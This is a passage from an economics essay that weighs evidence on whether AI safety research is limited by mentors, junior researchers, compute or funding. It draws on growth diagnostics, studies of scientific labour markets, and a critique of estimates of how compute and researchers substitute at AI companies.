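β₁ is roughly the percentage by which pay rises with one more year of school. Estimates average between 5 and 8 percent, and range from 1 to 20. The calculation needs every worker's pay, schooling, gender, and date and place of birth. For Chiapas, the poorest state in Mexico, the researchers used a 10 percent sample of the 2010 census. They found that workers there earned 35.8 percent less than workers with the same schooling, experience, gender and ethnic origin elsewhere in Mexico.

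A large pay gap remained after the researchers adjusted for school quality. They took scores from a national school test, removed the part that family income, schooling and ethnicity could predict, and recalculated pay as though Chiapas had schools of average quality.

The test of whether output moves with the input required data covering an even longer period. The schooling gap between workers in Chiapas and other Mexicans of their age narrowed from 3.2 years for those born in 1965 to 2.2 years for those born in 1987. But between the censuses of 1990 and 2010, wages in Chiapas fell further behind, by 18 percent in manufacturing and 35 percent in agriculture. For the workaround test, Santos and Hani use World Bank surveys of firms in many countries. For the camels and hippos test, they need data on exports by industry, the skill each industry uses, and each country's stock of skills and capital.

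AI safety is a small field, with no census of pay and nothing like school test scores to measure the quality of supervision. Its researchers move between employers that do different work under the same job title. A formal estimate based on a few dozen mentors would probably have margins of error too wide to distinguish a severe shortage from none.

Even good data on one sign of a binding constraint can mislead. Training workers may be an expensive way for firms to get around a skills shortage, and in Ecuador in 2017, 74 percent of firms did it, the third-highest share in the world. But fewer than 5 percent of firms there named an inadequately educated workforce as a major obstacle. In Chile fewer firms offered training, 58 percent in 2010, and 22 percent named poorly educated workers as their main obstacle. Santos and Hani conclude that Ecuador probably had more important problems and that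 Chilean firms were paying heavily for skills.

Economists also read prices together with unemployment. If a degree raises pay a lot and few graduates are unemployed, graduates are probably scarce. If it raises pay little and many graduates are unemployed, there are probably too many of them for the jobs available. If it raises pay a lot but many graduates are still unemployed, either they lack the skills employers want or something keeps employers and graduates apart. A research field could easily be in this last position, with mentors earning high salaries while experienced applicants cannot find a post.

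### Gaps between firms

In their 2009 study of manufacturing in China and India, Chang-Tai Hsieh and Peter Klenow asked whether a country's existing inputs are well distributed among its firms, rather than which input it lacks. If one more worker would bring in more money at one firm than at another, the country could produce more by moving workers. Economists call such a gap a wedge. More generally, a wedge is any difference between what a dollar spent on an input adds in one use and what a dollar adds elsewhere.

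Nobody observes marginal products directly, so Hsieh and Klenow inferred them. They assumed Cobb-Douglas production. For firms in the same industry, with the same weights and the same markup over cost, this gives

revenue from one more worker = c × revenue ÷ number of workers

where c is the same for every firm. Suppose c is 0.4 and two firms have 100 workers each. If one takes in $20 million and the other $10 million, another worker would bring in $80,000 at the first and $40,000 at the second. If both pay $50,000, something is stopping the first from hiring, perhaps a regulation or a lack of credit, and something is keeping the second too large, perhaps a subsidy. A similar calculation works for capital.

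In the model, better management alone would not explain the first firm's higher revenue per worker. Each firm sells its own product and has to cut its price to sell more. Without obstacles, a better-run firm would therefore expand until its price had fallen so far that a worker brought in no more there than at its rivals. Hsieh and Klenow estimated that if China and India narrowed their gaps to US levels, manufacturing productivity would rise by 30 to 50 percent in China and 40 to 60 percent in India. They used the United States as the yardstick, rather than a world without gaps, partly because errors in the data also look like gaps.

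A research group sells nothing, so it has no revenue to put into the formula. Grant income is a poor replacement because it measures what funders paid for the inputs, not what the results were worth. Papers per researcher doesn't help much either. If one group of ten publishes four papers a year and another group of ten publishes two, the first may have the better leader, but an eleventh member may still add less to it than to the second. There is no falling price to bring the two averages together as the first group grows. Hsieh and Klenow took their weights from American industries, but no research field is known to divide its inputs well enough to serve as a standard.

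### Objections and replies

Critics of growth diagnostics object that several constraints usually bind at once and affect one another. Hausmann and colleagues' model allows for this. In it, removing an obstacle brings a direct gain, measured by the obstacle's multiplier, but can also increase or reduce the harm that other obstacles do. Suppose tariffs protect both a country's steel and its cars, so it already makes too many cars. If it cuts only the steel tariff, cars become more profitable, the country makes even more of them, and it may end up worse off. A programme that recruits more juniors could do similar damage in a field where mentors' time is free to anyone who asks.

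They reply that nobody can work out all these interactions in advance, and that a reform with a large direct gain will probably still be worthwhile once the interactions are counted. They do not recommend attacking the largest distortion first, since a very high tax on foreign borrowing does little harm in a country with nothing to invest in. In *Diagnostics Before Prescription*, Rodrik also allows for more than one binding constraint, writing of the most serious "constraint(s)".

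The reply works less well when inputs are strong complements. In the earlier example of a field with 100 fixed teams, adding only a mentor or only a junior would produce no gain, so the second test should also cover combinations of inputs.

A diagnosis also goes out of date. The Dominican Republic had weak institutions but grew fast for a decade from the early 1990s, mainly because of tourism, export factories and remittances. Closed resorts could hire their own guards, and the factories had their own legal rules. A banking crisis ended the boom in 2002. Hausmann and colleagues think growth had raised the shadow price of good institutions until their absence became the binding constraint.

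The other main objection is that the answer depends on which prices are visible. Interest rates and wages are easy to look up, but ideas about what to produce have no market price. Hausmann and colleagues concluded largely by elimination that El Salvador's main problem was a lack of new products, after ruling out taxes, economic instability, weak property rights, poor infrastructure and labour rules. They say a full list of distortions is unknowable, so theirs could have missed the true obstacle. An analyst who ruled out money, compute and juniors in a research field and settled on "good research questions" could make the same mistake.

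Santos and Hani agree that visible prices can be meaningless, for instance where a government caps interest rates or subsidises electricity. They would estimate the hidden price, combine it with the other signs, and compare the input with its complements. They also expect the analyst to explain why the shortage persists. If mentors are the binding constraint in a research field, experienced researchers must have some reason not to supervise more people. Perhaps promotion depends on their own papers. If so, institutes that reward supervision should have more of it, which an analyst could check.

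## Statistical estimates of how research inputs combine

The four tests look for signs that an input binds. With enough data, an economist could try to estimate the production function, which would give every input's marginal product at once. Some economists studying research have looked at how organisations change their mix of inputs as prices change, and inferred how easily one input replaces another. Others have looked for historical accidents that suddenly added or removed a lot of one input, and counted the papers published afterwards.

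### Inferring σ from what AI companies buy

Whitfill and Wu asked whether AI systems that can do researchers' work could speed up AI research without more computing power. The answer depends heavily on σ, the elasticity of substitution between research compute and researchers' labour. Their data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for various years between 2014 and 2024.

Nobody can observe how much research effort a company gets from a given mix of people and processors. The method gets round this by assuming that each company buys its inputs as cheaply as it can. Suppose a company has decided how much research effort it wants. It then chooses research compute K and head count H to minimise

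w·H + r·K, subject to F(K, H) = the chosen effort

where w is a year's pay and r is the price of a unit of compute. At the cheapest mix, as in the example of mentors and juniors, the ratio of marginal products equals the ratio of prices:

marginal product of labour ÷ marginal product of compute = w/r

If F is a CES function with weight γ on compute, the left-hand side is ((1−γ)/γ) × (K/H)^(1/σ). Solving for K/H and taking logarithms gives the equation that Whitfill and Wu estimate:

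ln(K/H) = σ · ln(w/r) + σ · ln(γ/(1−γ))

The last term is a constant, so σ is the slope of a line. If labour becomes 10 percent more expensive relative to compute and companies respond with 5 percent more compute per employee, σ is about 0.5. If they respond with 27 percent more, σ is about 2.5. The regression gives each company its own constant, so lasting differences between companies don't affect the slope.

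This method works only if a company can buy as much of each input as it likes at the going price, which a field short of some input can't do. The earlier field has 100 mentors paid $300,000 each and 400 juniors paid $100,000 each, with equal weights and a true σ of 0.5. It has four juniors per mentor because it can't find more mentors. An analyst who knew the weights but thought the field had chosen this mix freely would solve 4 = 3^σ, get σ ≈ 1.26, and conclude that mentors and juniors are substitutes. A limit on how many chips a company could buy would distort the estimate for compute in a similar way.

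### Two answers from the same data

Whitfill and Wu estimate a σ of 2.58 (standard error 0.34) when they use compute as the input, which would mean that compute and labour can easily replace each other.

They were not satisfied with this version, because it ignores the size of the models under study. An experiment on a tiny model may say little about a huge one, so as the best models grow, useful experiments probably have to grow too. Their second version therefore replaces compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run:

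E = x · K/T

Here T is the compute the company uses to train its models, and x is the benefit of learning from smaller runs. If a company can extrapolate reliably from experiments a thousandth of the full size, x is 1,000. One experiment now costs r·T/x, which can rise even while compute gets cheaper. The same derivation then gives

ln(K/H) = σ · ln(w/r) + (1−σ) · ln T + constant

Whitfill and Wu regress the left-hand side on ln(w/r) and ln T, and take the coefficient on ln(w/r) as their estimate of σ. The estimate is −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. σ cannot be negative in the model, so they interpret the estimate as roughly zero, which would make experiments and labour perfect complements.

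The two versions give different estimates of σ because compute became much cheaper relative to pay over the period, while frontier experiments became more expensive relative to pay. Labour's share of spending fell, so companies shifted spending towards the other input. If that input is compute, they shifted towards something that was getting relatively cheaper, which a cost-minimiser does only when σ is above 1. If it is experiments, they shifted towards something that was getting relatively more expensive, which implies a σ below 1.

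The second estimate has a further weakness in the way Whitfill and Wu built their data. Companies don't publish their research compute. The news outlet The Information had reported that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and the researchers applied that ratio to every company in every year. With K always equal to T/3, the regression becomes

ln T − ln 3 − ln H = σ · ln(w/r) + b · ln T + constant

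Training compute now stands on both sides. Subtracting ln T from each side leaves

−ln H = σ · ln(w/r) + (b − 1) · ln T + constant

Least squares gives exactly the same σ for both equations, because moving ln T across changes only its own coefficient. Research compute has dropped out, leaving only head count on the left-hand side. The −0.10 means that, at a given level of training compute, a relative labour price 10 percent higher went with a staff about 1 percent larger. This describes hiring at four companies, but it can't show how companies trade people against experiments, because the number of experiments is fixed at x/3 throughout the data. The regression also explains 98 percent of the variation, but much of this comes from having training compute on both sides.

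Whitfill and Wu say in a footnote that the frontier estimate "could be badly wrong" for this reason. The model also offers a check that their tables leave out. The coefficient b should equal 1 − σ, and imposing this turns the equation into

ln H = σ · ln(r·T/w) + constant

σ is then the rate at which staff grows with the cost of a training run relative to pay. If that relative cost rose a hundredfold while staff grew tenfold (invented figures), σ would be 0.5. Inputs with a σ of 0.5 are still complements, but a long way from perfect ones.

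The second estimate depends on head count alone, so errors in head count matter a lot. The figures come from PitchBook, a business database that does not separate researchers from sales or product staff. Whitfill and Wu assume the mix of staff stayed constant, which seems unlikely for a company like OpenAI that began selling a mass-market product in late 2022. They also imputed much of the pay data from job advertisements, visa records and salary websites. They had average pay from company accounts only for DeepMind up to 2023 and for OpenAI from 2016 to 2018.

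They reran both versions on different samples and with different measures. Standard errors are in brackets.

| Data used | Firm-years | σ with compute as the input | σ with frontier experiments as the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 27 | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| 2020 onwards | 16 | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| Without 2024 | 23 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
| DeepMind only | 11 | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
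| Compute price calculated differently | 27 | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |
| Local wages as an instrument | 27 | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

Whitfill and Wu call the results qualitatively similar in every case. That holds for the last column, though every number there inherits the same one-third assumption. It doesn't hold for the column before it, where another way of calculating the price of compute moves σ from 2.58 to 0.89, on the other side of 1. The estimate from 2020 onwards is too imprecise to exclude 1. (The years they list for each company also add up to 25, not 27.)

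The last row deals with a different problem. If researchers learn to use compute better, their pay and the compute each of them uses may both rise, which would look like substitution even if no company had replaced researchers with compute. Whitfill and Wu therefore predict each company's labour price from local pay for skilled workers, which AI research is unlikely to affect, and use only the predicted variation. The estimates hardly change, but this method cannot fix the problems in the compute data.

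Whitfill and Wu say they don't know which version is right. If the version with compute alone were correct, adding training compute shouldn't change the coefficient, but the coefficient changes enormously. They also caution that the growth of training runs explains a large part of the variation, that the data are unreliable, and that both versions assume the CES form and workers of equal quality. I would add that they cluster their standard errors by company, and four companies are very few for that method. So we can't tell from these data whether σ for compute and labour is above or below 1. They plan randomised trials to measure it directly, which would remove the need to assume anything about prices.

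### Scientists and buildings in Germany

From 1933 the Nazi government dismissed Jewish and politically unwelcome scientists from German universities, and a decade later Allied bombs destroyed university buildings. Waldinger (2016), in *Bombs, brains, and science*, used both events to compare human and physical capital. Strong departments usually attract both good scientists and good facilities, so a simple comparison of departments can't separate the two. The dismissals and bombing had little to do with how promising a department's research was.

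A 10 percent loss of human capital lowered output by 0.2 standard deviations (a measure of how widely output normally varies) in the short run, and the drop persisted in the long run. A 10 percent loss of physical capital lowered output by 0.05 standard deviations, and the drop did not persist. If output followed a bell curve, the first loss would move a median department from the 50th percentile to about the 42nd, and the second to about the 48th.

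In a Cobb-Douglas function, the effect of losing a given share of an input is proportional to that input's weight. If scientists and buildings were the only inputs, returns to scale were constant, and losing scientists had four times the effect of losing the same share of buildings, scientists would have a weight of 80 percent and buildings 20 percent. The 20 percent is at the top of the range that Besiroglu and colleagues derived for capital from American spending records. The agreement may be partly luck, since those records count equipment and not buildings.

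Neither estimate shows which input was the binding constraint per mark spent, because Waldinger measures the effect of losing a tenth of each input without accounting for what that tenth cost. If a tenth of a department's scientists cost four times as much as a tenth of its buildings, the two losses would be equally large per mark. How long each loss lasted may be more useful to a donor. Universities could put up new buildings within some years but apparently could not replace the established scientists they had lost, so of the two inputs, only physical capital was in elastic supply in the long run.

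The two effects aren't enough to estimate σ either. That would require data on departments that suffered both losses. Suppose a department has balanced inputs with equal weights and loses half its scientists and then half its buildings. If σ is 2, the second loss reduces output by 84 percent as much as the first did. If σ is 0.5, it reduces output by only half as much, because many of the buildings were already idle. The difference almost vanishes when the losses are small, so a test would need departments that lost a very large share of both their scientists and their buildings in the war.

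Another natural experiment suggests that the result for buildings does not extend to all physical capital. *What Do Lab Disasters Tell Us about the Importance of Physical Capital* (Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition, 2021) summarises a study of fires, floods and explosions at research institutions, in which scientists who lost specialised physical capital had a substantial and persistent fall in output. A university can replace a lecture hall more easily than a purpose-built instrument. Gaining equipment can matter too. Besiroglu and colleagues cite a study which found that scientists near the Diamond Light Source, a British machine that produces intense X-rays, went on to publish more than British scientists elsewhere.

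Estimates based on German departments will also overstate what the whole field lost, because many dismissed scientists went on working in other countries.

### Soviet mathematicians in America

*The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, by Borjas and Doran, studies the opposite event, a sudden arrival of excellent researchers. For decades the Soviet government had controlled its mathematicians' travel, letters and publications, and Soviet and American mathematicians had come to specialize in different fields. In the late 1980s Soviet mathematicians published 1.4 papers on integral equations for every American one, but only 0.06 in statistics. After the Soviet Union collapsed, more than a thousand of them emigrated, and 336 settled in the United States.

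These 336 were very good. Between 1978 and 1991 they published an average of 17.8 papers each, against 6.7 for the 29,392 Americans in the study. They had also worked in a median of 5.5 fields, against 2 for the Americans.

The design compares Americans who worked on Soviet specialities, and so suddenly met new colleagues and new rivals, with Americans who didn't. Borjas and Doran measure the overlap in three ways. The simplest is the correlation, across 63 fields, between the share of a mathematician's papers in each field and the share of Soviet papers in it. They then estimate

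papers in a year = person's own level + effect of the year + effect of experience + θ × overlap (from 1992 on)

θ is −0.133. An American whose work overlapped perfectly with Soviet mathematics would have published 0.133 fewer papers a year than one whose work had no correlation with it. Over 17 years this comes to about 2.2 papers, a third of the 6.8 that the average American published in the period.

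That third comes from comparing two extremes, so it overstates the loss for most people. Among the ten most prolific Americans, the correlation ranged from −0.04 to 0.63, and at 0.63 the predicted loss is about 1.4 papers. On another of the three measures, the fall in papers could be due to chance. But citations to Americans' papers fell on all three, and the losses remain when the estimates allow each field its own trend. In the quarter of Americans with the most Soviet-like interests, the number of papers in the top tenth by citations fell by about a fifth. Those who wrote papers with an émigré didn't have this decline, but they didn't produce more top papers than before either, and they may have differed from the others to begin with.

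For mathematicians with under ten years' experience, moving from no correlation to a perfect one roughly tripled the rate at which they stopped publishing for good. For those with at least twenty years' experience, the estimated increase was about 10 percent.

American mathematicians lost about as much output as the émigrés published in the United States, and Borjas and Doran find no evidence that the newcomers greatly enlarged the "mathematics pie". But the émigrés wrote only about 9,000 papers from 1992 to 2008, or 27.2 each, which is under 5 percent of what the existing Americans published. Whether the total rose by a few percent or not at all depends on a guess at what Americans would have written otherwise, based on how output changed with age before 1992.

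If the newcomers added little, a shortage of posts and money probably limited the field. In 1991, 12 percent of new American mathematics PhDs were unemployed, and the American Mathematical Society named highly qualified recent immigrants as a leading cause. Federal spending on university research in mathematics fell slightly after inflation during the 1990s. Arthur Jaffe, the chairman of Harvard's mathematics department, and Derek Bok, the university's president, asked 54 foundations for money to help Soviet mathematicians settle into American mathematics, and every one refused. The losses were no smaller after 2000 than in the 1990s, so the field doesn't seem to have created enough posts for the newcomers.

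An additional post had a high shadow price and an additional mathematician, even an outstanding one, had a low one, as expected when people and posts are complements. This also fits Waldinger's result. A department that loses scientists it can't replace lacks the right people to fill its posts or laboratories, while a field that gains scientists without gaining posts lacks places to employ them.

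The evidence from mathematics also has a less gloomy interpretation. Journals have limited space and readers have limited time, so counts of papers and citations may stay flat even when ideas improve. Borjas and Doran compared countries and found that competition for both publication and jobs affected productivity. Limited journal space restricts recognition, and affects discovery only indirectly. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis told the *New York Times* in 1990 that a Soviet visitor was helping him with a problem that had stumped him for 20 years. The share of American citations that went to Soviet work roughly tripled after 1990, so Americans were using the new knowledge in ways that a paper count would capture little of.

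In the same study, students of émigré advisers had higher lifetime productivity than other students at the same institution, but students of American advisers with Soviet-like interests lost more than these students gained. Borjas and Doran also cite two earlier papers by Waldinger on Nazi Germany, which found that doctoral students suffered when star scientists left, but the colleagues who stayed did not become less productive. Another study they cite found that a star scientist's coauthors published much less after the star died. Together these results suggest that a senior researcher contributes mainly through students and direct collaborators, and much less through other colleagues. They don't show whether one more mentor is worth more than another use of the same money.

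In AI safety, money has arrived faster than people, nearly the reverse of American mathematics after 1992. Experienced researchers who moved into the field now would probably find funders willing to pay them, so the Soviet result is a poor guide to how much they would add. A closer parallel is the doubling of the budget of the National Institutes of Health, America's main funder of medical research.

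### Measured, borrowed and assumed values

Several recent papers that model AI research use a value of σ that nobody estimated from data on AI research. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (Douglas and Verstyuk, 2025) models the field's output as a Cobb-Douglas function of computing capital and the number of people in relevant occupations, which fixes σ at 1. It gives capital a weight of 20 percent because payroll is about 80 percent of value added at American research and development organisations. It fits only the scale factor to the data.

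If computing capital has a weight of 0.2 and doubles every two years, output should double about every ten years. The numbers of papers and patents have grown at roughly that rate, while scores on AI benchmarks have doubled faster, every two and a half to three years. Douglas and Verstyuk suggest that the compute devoted to AI grew faster than their series shows, and they may well be right. But a smooth trend in output is weak evidence about σ, because an error in the elasticity can cancel an error in measuring an input.

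Besiroglu and colleagues collected data on the compute and performance of 151 image-recognition models published between 2012 and 2021, and estimated each team's skill from its members' publication records. They find that deep learning is roughly five times as capital-intensive as American science and engineering research. This is an estimate of capital's weight, but their main model fixes the elasticity of substitution, σ, at 1, and they try other values only as a check.

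Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, treats AI research as a range of tasks, some of which AI can do, and asks whether progress could keep accelerating with a fixed number of chips and people. He assumes the tasks are complements (σ below 1), so those that only humans can do hold back the rest. He takes his value of 0.61 from GATE, Epoch AI's model of automation. He notes that such models usually set σ between 0.5 and 0.67, based on economy-wide estimates of how easily capital replaces labour. He also cites Whitfill and Wu, whose estimates range from perfect complements to substitutes, but he tests values only up to 0.83.

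This hardly matters for his conclusion. Progress accelerates in his model only if AI takes over tasks fast enough and does the automated tasks with less and less compute. Only the first condition involves σ. Both hold in 49 percent of his simulations. If σ were above 1, only the second would be needed, and it holds in 56 percent. Tadepalli calculates that σ accounts for only 2 percent of the uncertainty about the outcome, partly because "compute" in his model means the chips that run AI researchers. He leaves out compute for experiments, the input for which Whitfill and Wu's two answers differ most, and says his model can't show whether a shortage of it would stop the acceleration.

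A borrowed σ is therefore harmless for some questions and decisive for others, such as the earlier choice between hiring mentors and hiring juniors.

None of these studies measured AI safety research. The company head counts presumably include safety staff but don't count them separately, and a σ for compute and labour at a company training giant models may not hold for a small nonprofit that tests them. It also doesn't cover mentors and juniors, or grantmakers. Estimates from mathematics or from German departments would apply even less well, since the theorists in those studies needed little equipment and nobody in them needed compute on today's scale.

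A funder could estimate how mentors and juniors combine in safety research by running an experiment on comparable groups. Some would get an extra junior, some a fixed number of hours from an outside mentor, some both and some neither. If the gain from both exceeded the sum of the gains from each alone, mentors and juniors reinforce each other in these groups, and the size of the excess would help to estimate σ. Asking researchers what they would trade for an extra hire would cost less, but it would only collect their opinions about the same quantity. The field is small, though, and even with ten groups in each arm of the experiment, one unusually good paper could decide the result.

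## What wages show

A salary records what an employer actually paid for a researcher, so it is harder evidence than an opinion about what another researcher would be worth. In a competitive market, an employer keeps hiring until the last person adds only as much as she costs. Pay then follows marginal product, multiplied by what the buyer will give for the output:

pay = value of a unit of output × marginal product

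If mentors are in short supply, employers will compete for them, and mentors' pay should rise relative to that of other experienced scientists. The change in relative pay is better evidence of a shortage than its level, because a profession that takes ten years to enter pays well even when it has enough people.

The first term on the right is a problem because pay also rises when buyers decide to spend more on the output, even if another researcher would add no more knowledge than before.

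### Engineers in the 1950s

In the 1950s American employers complained that they could not find enough engineers and scientists, and economists disagreed about whether the complaint made sense. Blank and Stigler (1957), in *The Demand and Supply of Scientific Personnel*, argued that salaries will rise if employers want more engineers than exist. They found that engineers' pay had fallen behind other people's over the first half of the century and concluded that the supply was increasingly ample. They dismissed an upturn after 1950 as minor.

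*The Shortage of Scientists and Engineers* (Folk 1968) used more years of data and found that the upturn had continued into the 1960s. Folk wrote that Blank and Stigler "simply published too soon." When he updated their series, engineers had gained on wage earners in general, but not clearly on other professions. Employers struggled to find aeronautical and electrical engineers throughout the period, while chemical, civil, mining and industrial engineers were fairly plentiful. Average pay in AI safety could similarly hide a shortage of mentors.

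Employers went on reporting unfilled posts for years while pay rose, although rising pay should attract people and end a shortage. Arrow and Capron (1959), in *Dynamic Shortages and Price Rises*, explained how the shortage and the pay rises could continue together. When demand jumps, employers take time to notice that their offers are too low and to raise them. If demand has grown again by then, the new offers are also too low. According to the summary in *How to Define Labour Shortage* (Köllő, Nagy and Tóth), the shortage depends on how fast demand grows, how fast pay reacts, and how strongly employers and workers respond to pay. Long-term contracts, for example, slow the reaction of pay.

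Arrow (1958), in *Price-Quantity Adjustments in Multiple Markets with Rising Demands*, worked out the mathematics for many markets together. For a single market it reduces to three equations:

D = d + e·t − b·p

S = c + a·p

dp/dt = k·(D − S)

D is the number of posts employers want to fill at pay p, and S is the number of people willing to take them. Demand grows by e posts a year at any given pay. Raising pay by one unit removes b posts from demand and adds a people to supply. The constant k measures how fast employers raise pay for each post they can't fill. If X stands for the unfilled posts, D − S, then

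dX/dt = e − k(a + b)·X

Starting from zero, X rises until the two terms on the right cancel, which happens at

X = e ÷ [k(a + b)]

From then on pay rises by e/(a + b) a year and never catches up with demand.

Suppose employers want 100 more researchers each year, and each $1,000 increase in pay removes three posts and attracts two people. Pay then ends up rising by $20,000 a year. If employers raise pay by $500 a year for each unfilled post, 40 posts stay open. If they raise it by only $250 for each unfilled post, 80 stay open, but pay still rises by $20,000 a year. Pay growth alone therefore can't show how many posts are open.

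Pay also understates what researchers are worth to their employers during such a shortage. With 40 posts open, pay would have to rise by about $13,000 before employers stopped wanting more staff, so the last person hired is worth about $13,000 more than she earns. The only problem in this market is that employers react slowly, and if demand stopped growing, half of the open posts would disappear within about three months. When a is smaller, more posts stay open and pay rises faster. The model assumes that supply responds to pay at once, which is more realistic for engineers who change jobs than for mentors, who take years to train.

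Arrow's full model links the markets for different kinds of engineer, because employers can replace one kind with another and engineers can change specialities. He proved that steadily growing demand for some kinds will usually raise pay for every kind, even those for which demand has not grown. Pay for AI safety researchers could therefore rise just because companies want more people to build commercial AI products.

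Some complaints of shortage come from employers whose rivals have outbid them. In *An Economic Analysis of the Market for Scientists and Engineers*, a study published by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, Alchian, Arrow and Capron (1958) asked in what sense a shortage could exist at all. The blog post *Edmund Phelps on economic growth and skill shortages* reproduces their comparison with the "servant shortage" of the Second World War, when households that could no longer afford servants preferred to say that there was a shortage. The economists suspected that many firms losing engineers were in the same position, although they had no specific evidence.

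Folk also described employers who could not raise pay even when they wanted to. Colleges found it hard to pay engineering professors more without paying all professors more. School systems with a single salary scale could not compete for mathematics teachers, so untrained people taught many of the classes. He called this a "controlled price" shortage. Pay barely moves in such a market, and the shortage shows up as empty posts and weaker staff.

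### Federal money and scientists' pay

Salaries make up most spending on research and development (R&D), and the number of scientists responds little to pay. Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, used wage data from the Current Population Survey, a regular survey of American households, and found that federal R&D spending raises scientists' pay significantly, especially in fields related to defence.

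Federal R&D spending rose by 11 percent relative to GDP during the defence build-up of 1980 to 1984. Goolsbee's estimates, as reported in Romer (2001), *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists*, imply that this raised physicists' pay by 6.2 percent and aeronautical engineers' pay by 5 percent. Mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers, whose work had little to do with defence, got no such rise, according to *Rerouting the Pork Barrel*, a column on the writer Virginia Postrel's website.

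Goolsbee concluded that conventional estimates of the effectiveness of R&D policy may be 30 to 50 percent too high, because some of the money only raises the pay of people who were already doing research. If so, a programme conventionally estimated to have produced 100 extra projects really produced 67 to 77. Companies without federal money also have to match the higher pay, so they can afford less research of their own. The overstatement could be smaller if better pay drew more talented people into laboratories, since a wage survey doesn't measure talent.

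His result supports half of the wage argument, because pay did rise in the fields where buyers wanted more people than they could get. But the rise followed the government's budget, so a physicist could earn more in 1984 than in 1980 without producing more knowledge. Similarly, if pay at AI safety nonprofits rises after a large increase in philanthropic funding, we learn that funders want more research and that researchers are not easy to find, but not how much research one more of them would add.

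Romer based a policy argument on the same point. He wrote research spending as E = N × w, where N is the number of scientists and engineers and w is their average pay. If N is fixed, more spending can only raise w, and a firm that wins a grant can hire more people only by taking them from other firms. He argued that the American government had subsidised demand for scientists for twenty years, through tax credits and grants, without checking whether universities would supply more of them.

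He considered three replies. The first is that grants also buy equipment, which manufacturers can make more of. But equipment was only 5 to 7 percent of university research spending, so a government that wants more of it could subsidise it directly for much less. The second is that grants might move scientists to better projects, though Romer noted that even strong supporters of the subsidies hesitated to claim officials choose better than the market. The third is that higher pay eventually brings in more scientists.

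Romer's evidence on that last reply is mixed. American universities awarded no more undergraduate engineering degrees in 1995 than in 1981. Romer blamed the universities, which had little reason to make room for more science students because they had already invested in teachers of other subjects and faced internal pressure to keep their departments in proportion. In a sample of 21 selective universities, 54 percent of students in second-level mathematics courses got an A or a B, against 85 percent in English. Students also had trouble finding out what they might earn. When Romer's assistant asked sixty leading graduate departments in science and engineering for salary information, none supplied it, while most of the business and law schools he asked did. Foreign students responded far more strongly than Americans. Between 1986 and 1995, the number of science and engineering doctorates going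 to noncitizens doubled from about 4,500 to 9,000, while the number going to citizens rose from about 8,000 to 10,000.

Romer therefore wanted the government to pay to increase the supply of scientists, with training grants for universities that produced more science graduates and better fellowships for graduate students. This is sensible advice when funders are competing for a fixed number of scientists, but not when graduates are struggling to find posts, as the American mathematicians in Borjas and Doran's study were. Romer himself worried about scientists stuck in dead-end postdoctoral jobs.

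AI safety is closer to his first case, because its funding has grown much faster than its staff. But training more juniors takes mentors' time, so a subsidy for supply can stall if there are too few mentors. The response of foreign students suggests that staff could also come from people who already have most of the skills, which for AI safety means machine learning engineers and scientists from neighbouring fields.

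### Reading pay in AI safety

The wage test compares the pay of safety researchers over several years with the pay of people with similar skills. There is no census of pay in the field, so an analyst would have to start from the salary ranges in job advertisements. These often leave out company shares, which can be a large part of a researcher's pay at an AI company.

Whether wages show a shortage depends on the comparison group, which can be hard to choose. *How Do We Know Occupational Labor Shortages Exist?* (Barnow, Trutko and Piatak, 2013) argues that a shortage should raise an occupation's pay relative to occupations with similar requirements, unless those occupations are also short of workers. Machine learning engineers are the natural comparison for AI safety researchers, and AI companies compete hard for them. If pay for both groups rises by a third, relative pay stays flat even though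 both may be scarce. If the analyst compares safety researchers with biologists instead, safety researchers' pay will seem to rise sharply, partly because of commercial demand for AI.

Differences between employers are even harder to interpret. AI companies generally pay researchers far more than nonprofits or government institutes do. Suppose an engineer has three offers for similar safety work: $450,000 a year from a company, $200,000 from a nonprofit and $130,000 from a government institute (invented figures). If pay measured marginal product, she would produce more than three times as much safety research at the company as at the institute. That is implausible, and the pay gaps have other explanations.

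An AI company's salary offer to a safety researcher depends on what she could do for its products. Even if its safety team sells nothing, she could move to a product team or to a rival, so the company has to pay her roughly what her skills would earn there. A high salary for her is therefore mostly evidence about the profits that companies expect from AI.

The nonprofit does not sell its research, so its salaries depend on what donors will allow and what staff will accept. Some donors dislike high salaries at charities, whatever the employee achieves, and staff often accept less because they care about the work. An engineer who turns down $450,000 for $200,000 gives up $250,000 a year, so the work and its results are worth at least that much to her. Her salary shows only that the nonprofit thinks she is worth at least $200,000. It does not measure what she gave up or the value of what she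 produces.

Government institutes face Folk's controlled prices. If an institute has to keep engineers' pay in line with that of other officials, their pay will stay flat even through a severe shortage, so low pay there doesn't show that the institute has enough engineers.

The gap between senior and junior pay within a single nonprofit is a little more informative. Limits on high salaries affect senior staff most, so if a nonprofit pays its mentors twice as much as its juniors, it probably values another mentor more than twice as much as another junior. This would help a donor choose between the two, although the employer could be wrong about what either adds.

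### Should nonprofits just pay more?

A nonprofit that pays less than half of what its candidates could earn elsewhere and can't fill its posts may look like the households that complained about servants. On this view, it is short of money or unwilling to spend it, and "shortage of talent" is the wrong name for the problem. The objection has force because low pay shuts out people who support children or parents or have large debts, and they may be as able and committed as those who can afford the job. Low pay can also lead the strongest staff to leave while those with no better offer stay.

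The usual reply is that a raise has to go to everybody, as in the earlier example of the hundred mentors. If a nonprofit pays 30 researchers $200,000 each, and has to offer $250,000 to attract one more and give the others the same, the extra person costs it $1.75 million. The cost per additional person falls if the raises also keep people from leaving. If two of the 30 would otherwise have left, the nonprofit spends $2.15 million more than it would have and has three more people, at about $717,000 each.

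For the field as a whole, this reply is weaker than it sounds because the field is small. McAleese's 2025 count included about 515 technical staff outside OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Raising each one's pay by $50,000 would cost about $26 million a year, less than 3 percent of the more than $1 billion that Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026. Even if the true head count is twice as high, the cost would be about 5 percent. Funders could afford the raises, though they have reason to hesitate, because they would have to pay the higher salaries every year and employers find it hard to cut pay later.

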